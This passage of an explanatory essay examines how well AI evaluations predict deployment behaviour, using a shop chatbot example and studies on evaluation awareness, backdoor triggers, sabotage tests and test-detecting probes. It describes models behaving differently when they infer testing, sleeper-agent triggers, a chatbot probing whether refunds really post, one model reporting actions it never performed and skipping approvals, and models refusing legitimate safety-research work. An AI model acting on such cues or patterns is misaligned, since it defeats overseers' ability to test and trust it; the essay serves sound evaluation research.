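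Each model judged different transcripts, so the comparison does not isolate the judge's effect. But Kissane and colleagues varied the judge and the tested model separately in one coding scenario, using Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2. Changing the judge greatly changed the win rate, but changing the tested model made little difference.

The choice of questions can also make a judge look weaker than it is. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model, rather than choosing them for each model, could lower the measured AUROC by up to 0.08. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, since a model could hide its ability to recognise tests by giving wrong answers.

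The same risk applies when a copy of the tested model helps make the tests realistic, as in critique refinement. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the model some influence over its own audit. They saw no sign of collusion and expect evaluators could still detect it in current models, but they did not investigate it.

The shop could avoid relying on the model's answers by adding a classification layer to a copy of the chatbot's model and training it on messages with known sources. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a LessWrong post, recommends this kind of training and says a model with roughly expert-level ability probably couldn't subvert it. The classifier starts with the chatbot's knowledge of language, arithmetic and the internet, but still needs enough examples to learn which clues matter.

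### Rare triggers

Even if the best possible classifier could distinguish test messages from customers' messages with only 51% accuracy, the chatbot could still fail on 2% of customers' messages and none of the test messages. In 100,000 conversations, that would be 2,000 forbidden promises. The trigger might be a product name that staff never use, or a message that switches from English to Polish halfway through.

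The shop would need about 15,500 held-out messages for an 80% chance of distinguishing an accuracy of 51% from guessing. If it already suspects a particular trigger, it needs far fewer. Among 400 messages from each domain, a trigger present in 2% of customers' messages and none of the staff's would appear about eight times. If the trigger were equally common in both domains, the chance that all eight came from customers would be one in 256.

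That calculation works only for a trigger chosen in advance. If the shop searched through 10,000 clues that each occurred eight times, about 39 would by chance appear only in customers' messages. The shop would then have to check the candidates on new messages, and a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 messages would probably not be among them.

Even a test set that perfectly matches the distribution of deployment data can miss rare triggers. If a trigger occurs in one message in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 messages drawn directly from the shop's customer traffic has about a 90% chance of not including it. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the shop can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Replayed conversations have the same weakness, and OpenAI does not expect Deployment Simulation to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

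A model with a backdoor can behave well until it encounters a specific cue. Santos-Grueiro describes the best-known early example, the 2024 "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, whose triggered misbehaviour survived common safety training. This is now an old result about old models, and because the researchers planted the triggers deliberately, it does not show how often ordinary training creates them. Santos-Grueiro's own date-trigger experiment is a poor guide to rare triggers, because the year appeared in the prompts and marked the two regimes exactly.

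In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), fine-tuning made a Llama model with 3 billion parameters comply perfectly when the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated, but behave differently when the prompt only implied this. The paper also proves that if a model can respond to signs of testing, a finite set of tests cannot single out one explanation of its good behaviour, because other models would give the same answers in the tests and different answers elsewhere.

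This result is consistent with the behavioural bound. If the test messages and the customers' messages have the same distribution, two models with the same failure rate on one also have the same rate on the other. But the models may still differ on inputs that are too rare to affect the average, and on inputs that neither distribution contains. Santos-Grueiro also points out that a model may depend on signs of testing because it generalises badly or because it pursues different objectives in different situations, and that the test results look the same in both cases.

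The shop can look for rare triggers by making small changes to its test messages and comparing the chatbot's answers. It might run each message with today's date and a date next year, with and without a spelling mistake in the product name, and in each language its customers use. This can reveal triggers that someone thinks to try. To find the others, the shop has to monitor real conversations after release.

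Activation steering is a possible check that does not require comparing inputs. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in evaluations than in deployment. Steering then made the model write code in tests as it would in deployment. They calculated the steering direction from the model before this training, so the check did not depend on knowing the habit in advance.

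Donnelly and colleagues had less success with a similar model, which still put its section sign on most answers to exam-style questions when steered. Steering also changes only whether the model seems to treat a situation as deployment. If a particular product name makes the chatbot fail, steering would not reveal the failure unless a test included that name.

### Evidence that builds up over a conversation

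A classifier trained on single messages can miss a difference that becomes obvious over a long conversation. Suppose each turn gives a score for how artificial it seems. In both domains, the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, but the synthetic scores are higher by a quarter of a standard deviation on average. If the turns are independent, the best possible accuracy after $k$ turns is

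$$\text{accuracy}(k) = \Phi\!\left(0.125\sqrt{k}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. This is the same calculation as for Bischoff and colleagues' shifted distributions, with turns in place of dimensions.

| Turns | Best possible accuracy | Largest possible behavioural gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 10 points |
| 25 | 73% | 47 points |
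| 100 | 89% | 79 points |

A chatbot could therefore behave almost identically in both domains at the start of a conversation and very differently near the end. Santos-Grueiro makes the same point about weak signs that a model is being tested, which may be enough to change its behaviour reliably when it combines them over time.

The figures depend on turns being independent. In real conversations, an unusually formal customer tends to be formal throughout, so later turns add less information. If the scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1, the best accuracy after 100 turns is only 65%. On the other hand, some clues exist only in the combination of turns. For example, a simulated customer might describe the sofa as grey at the start and blue ten messages later.

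Some evidence suggests that longer tests are less realistic. When Ahlqvist and colleagues let audits run longer, the attempts they selected were three to five times as long as ordinary audits. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even the most realistic attempts were about as easy to identify as ordinary audits, despite the extra computing power. The researchers suggest that length may be the reason. But they did not vary length alone, and a judge may use length itself as a clue.

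Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail in ways unrelated to recognising a test. In the longer, more realistic audits, Opus 4.8 sometimes reported actions it had not performed or skipped a required approval. It had fewer opportunities to do so in the shorter audits. A test set of single messages would miss such failures even if every message were perfectly realistic.

The shop should train separate classifiers on the first turn, the first five turns and whole conversations to see how quickly accuracy rises, and record the chatbot's failure rate at each stage. Each conversation counts as one example in the margin of error, so 100 long conversations provide much less evidence about separability than thousands of independent messages would.

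### Where a stronger classifier stops helping

With enough data, a stronger classifier could find an unusual order number, a rare phrase or a contradiction between two turns, because each of them appears in the inputs that the shop compares. Other causes of a behavioural gap leave no trace there. Let $p_{\text{past}}$ be the rate at which the new chatbot would have failed if it had served the customers in the shop's real sample. The gap between tests and future deployment is then

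$$p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{future}} = \left(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{past}}\right) + \left(p_{\text{past}} - p_{\text{future}}\right).$$

A classifier can limit the first difference, as long as the compared inputs include everything that affects the chatbot's behaviour. It gives no information about the second, which depends on inputs and conditions that did not exist when the shop collected its sample.

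### Tasks missing from the real sample

A small overall distance also allows large differences on uncommon tasks. Suppose a task makes up a share $q$ of both domains. A behavioural gap of $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ on that task contributes $q\,\Delta_{\text{task}}$ to the overall difference, which cannot exceed the total variation distance, so

$$\Delta_{\text{task}} \le \frac{\mathrm{TV}}{q}.$$

If the total variation distance is 0.02 and a task makes up 5% of both sets, the chatbot's failure rate on that task can differ by up to 40 percentage points between the sets. If the task makes up 2% or less, the failure rate can differ by any amount. If the real sample contains no requests for a neighbour's address, the shop cannot compare the wording of its synthetic address requests with real ones.

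The UK AI Security Institute addressed this problem by separating two reasons a model might recognise a test. The task may be suspicious, or the environment may be unconvincing, for example because the simulated user or the tool call results seem artificial. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company.

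Souly and colleagues started with real sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each session, and an improved version of Petri simulated a new session with the same task, copying Claude Code's tools and the way it manages a conversation. The researchers then used the same simulated environment for the sabotage tests.

| Sessions | Task | Environment | How models judged them |
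|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | Ordinary | Real | Used for comparison |
| Re-created use | Ordinary | Simulated | Near chance, with 62% accuracy for the best model |
| Sabotage tests | Opportunity for sabotage | Simulated | More test-like than real use, according to every judge |

The judges were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They could not reliably tell the re-created sessions from real use, where only the environment differed. The sabotage tests used the same environment as the re-created sessions but were still easy to recognise, so the models recognised them mostly by the task. In their explanations, the models often mentioned how sensitive and important the situation was, which supports this conclusion.

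The near-chance results need some caution. Most of the models did worse than chance, and a judge that is consistently wrong separates the two sets as well as one that is consistently right. The real sessions all came from Sonnet 4.5, whereas each judge had produced the simulated sessions it saw. Li and colleagues later found that every judge rated Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, so the model's style may have masked flaws in the simulation. In a similar comparison by Ahlqvist and colleagues, newer models did better, usually identifying the simulated version of a real coding task.

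Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself leads the chatbot to recognise that it is being tested. If the same task would make the chatbot just as suspicious in deployment, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour there. This argument requires the chatbot to be about as suspicious of a real address request as of a simulated one.

There is some evidence that real requests can look like tests to a model. Sonnet 4.5 rated real harmful chats as unrealistic. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening message of such a chat and asked for a new reply, both sometimes mentioned a test, though only in about 1% of cases. A model may also be suspicious without saying so. When a model refuses a harmful request in a test, it may therefore be acting on a suspicion it would also have had with a real user.

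Behaviour in recognisable tests can also match behaviour in real use. Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the UK tests. While preparing the study, Souly and colleagues twice saw Sonnet 4.5 refuse to help with their own work, once when asked to format text that described the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the refusals also happened outside simulations.

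The study found no confirmed sabotage. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might commit sabotage only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, or in response to a trigger they did not try. They had no sessions in which a model could commit sabotage in a real environment, because such sessions would have given it the chance to do real damage.

The shop could fill this gap because its address requests are less dangerous. An employee could place an ordinary order through the website and ask the live chatbot for the address of a colleague who has agreed to take part. If the chatbot refuses in the simulation but reveals the address in the live service, the environment is probably affecting its behaviour. The shop would need a few hundred requests to measure a small difference and would have to prevent the chatbot from revealing anyone else's details.

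### Information outside the compared inputs

The shop's classifier may read only customers' messages, while the chatbot also receives its instructions, search results from the order system and details of the customer's account. The messages could be identical in both domains even though the accounts differ. Suppose all the test accounts are new, but 30% of real customers have returned something before. If the chatbot makes a forbidden promise to one in five customers with an earlier return and to nobody else, it fails in 6% of real conversations and none of the tests.

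Leaving the assistant's replies out of the classifier's input can create the same problem, because in a replayed conversation the new chatbot still sees the old chatbot's replies and may recognise their style. Li and colleagues tested whether having the judging model rewrite the end of each conversation would remove such clues. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, which model had written the original transcript still explained about as much of the variation in the judges' scores as before. Rewriting only the last reply would therefore leave the new chatbot with clues from the old one.

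The chatbot can also act to obtain information. It might issue a refund and then check whether the refund appears in the customer's account. If a test system returns "refund issued" but never updates the account, the chatbot could tell it apart from the real system. No classifier trained on customers' opening messages could find this difference, because it appears only after the chatbot has acted.

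Some of these clues are hard to remove because a test must limit the harm the chatbot can do, while in deployment the shop wants it to send real vouchers and change real delivery dates. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* argues that a strategic AI should care less about whether it is in a test than about whether an action could backfire and what it would gain if the action succeeded.

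*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* suggests having people explore the environment before the tested model does. A red team (a group that looks for weaknesses) would enter either a test environment or one with real access to coding tools, a computing cluster and the internet, and try to work out which it was in. The organisers would also train a classifier on the transcripts of these attempts. If neither the people nor the classifier could tell the environments apart, this would be some evidence that a model with no more than expert-level ability couldn't either.

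A classifier that sees only prompts is much cheaper and completely safe, and the post recommends starting with one to discard obviously unrealistic tests. But if it can't tell tests from deployment, that shows little about whether a model that can explore could. Collecting transcripts from a weaker model that is already in use is a compromise, although such a model may do little to find out whether it is being tested.

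The proposal has not yet produced results, and the post acknowledges a gap in it. Language models can infer a surprising amount about a text's author from a short sample, and they might use these inferences to decide what to investigate. The human team decides what to explore without that help, and the classifier can only analyse what the team has already found. Other differences may make the test easier for people than for a model. For instance, people notice how long they wait for a reply.

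The shop could run a simpler version by having two employees use the test system and the live system through the same interface the chatbot uses. They could look up orders, issue a small voucher and check whether it arrives. If they find a reliable difference, the chatbot might find it too.

### Customers and systems that react to the chatbot

The shop's real messages came from people writing to the old chatbot or to human staff, and a new chatbot changes what people write. Suppose the new chatbot makes forbidden promises in 40% of conversations in which a customer threatens legal action and in 1% of the others. If 1% of customers make such threats, the overall failure rate is 1.4%. If customers learn that threats work and 15% of them start making them, the rate rises to 6.9%, even though the original test set may have matched the original customers perfectly.

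Software can find such weaknesses faster than people. Some real traffic already comes from automated systems, which is why Li and colleagues dropped a question that assumed every real conversation involves a human user. If a customer's AI assistant rewords a refund request 50 times, and the chatbot has an independent 2% chance of wrongly agreeing to each version, the assistant has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Each message might look like an ordinary customer's, and the failure rate per message would still be 2%.

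A domain classifier cannot predict how customers will react to the new chatbot from messages written before it existed. The shop can give simulated customers a goal and let them change their approach when the chatbot refuses. It should report how often they eventually succeed, as well as the failure rate per message. Releasing the chatbot to a small group of customers first would show how people respond at the start. It may not show how they behave after exchanging tips, so the shop needs to keep measuring as the release grows.

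### Changes after the real sample

Deployment data also go out of date even if customers do not react to the chatbot. The shop may start selling garden furniture, open in another country or receive many complaints about one faulty sofa. If 10% of future conversations concern a product that did not exist when the shop collected its sample, the old data place no bound on the failure rate in those conversations, just as the staff's messages placed none on the failure rate for customers who mix two languages.

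The shop can track this kind of change by training a domain classifier to separate the original sample from each month's new messages. The total variation distance between the test set and current traffic is at most the distance from the test set to the original sample plus the distance from that sample to current traffic. If the best possible accuracies for those two comparisons are 51% and 56%, the current behavioural gap can be as large as 2 + 12 = 14 percentage points.

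Even this check can miss a change in what counts as a failure. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 but forgets to update the chatbot's instructions. If 4% of customers ask to return something they bought between 30 and 60 days ago, and the chatbot always agrees, its failure rate rises by four percentage points. Because the messages and replies haven't changed, the shop would have to grade the replies again under the new terms to detect the increase.

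Over time, a deployed model can also encounter real evidence that no test before release can contain. After six months in service, a chatbot with web access could find customers' reviews of it, and one with a memory could recall thousands of earlier conversations. Before release, an evaluator can invent reviews and memories but has no real ones to compare them with. The shop could instead repeat its address requests in the live service every few months and check a random sample of recent conversations for the ordinary failures.
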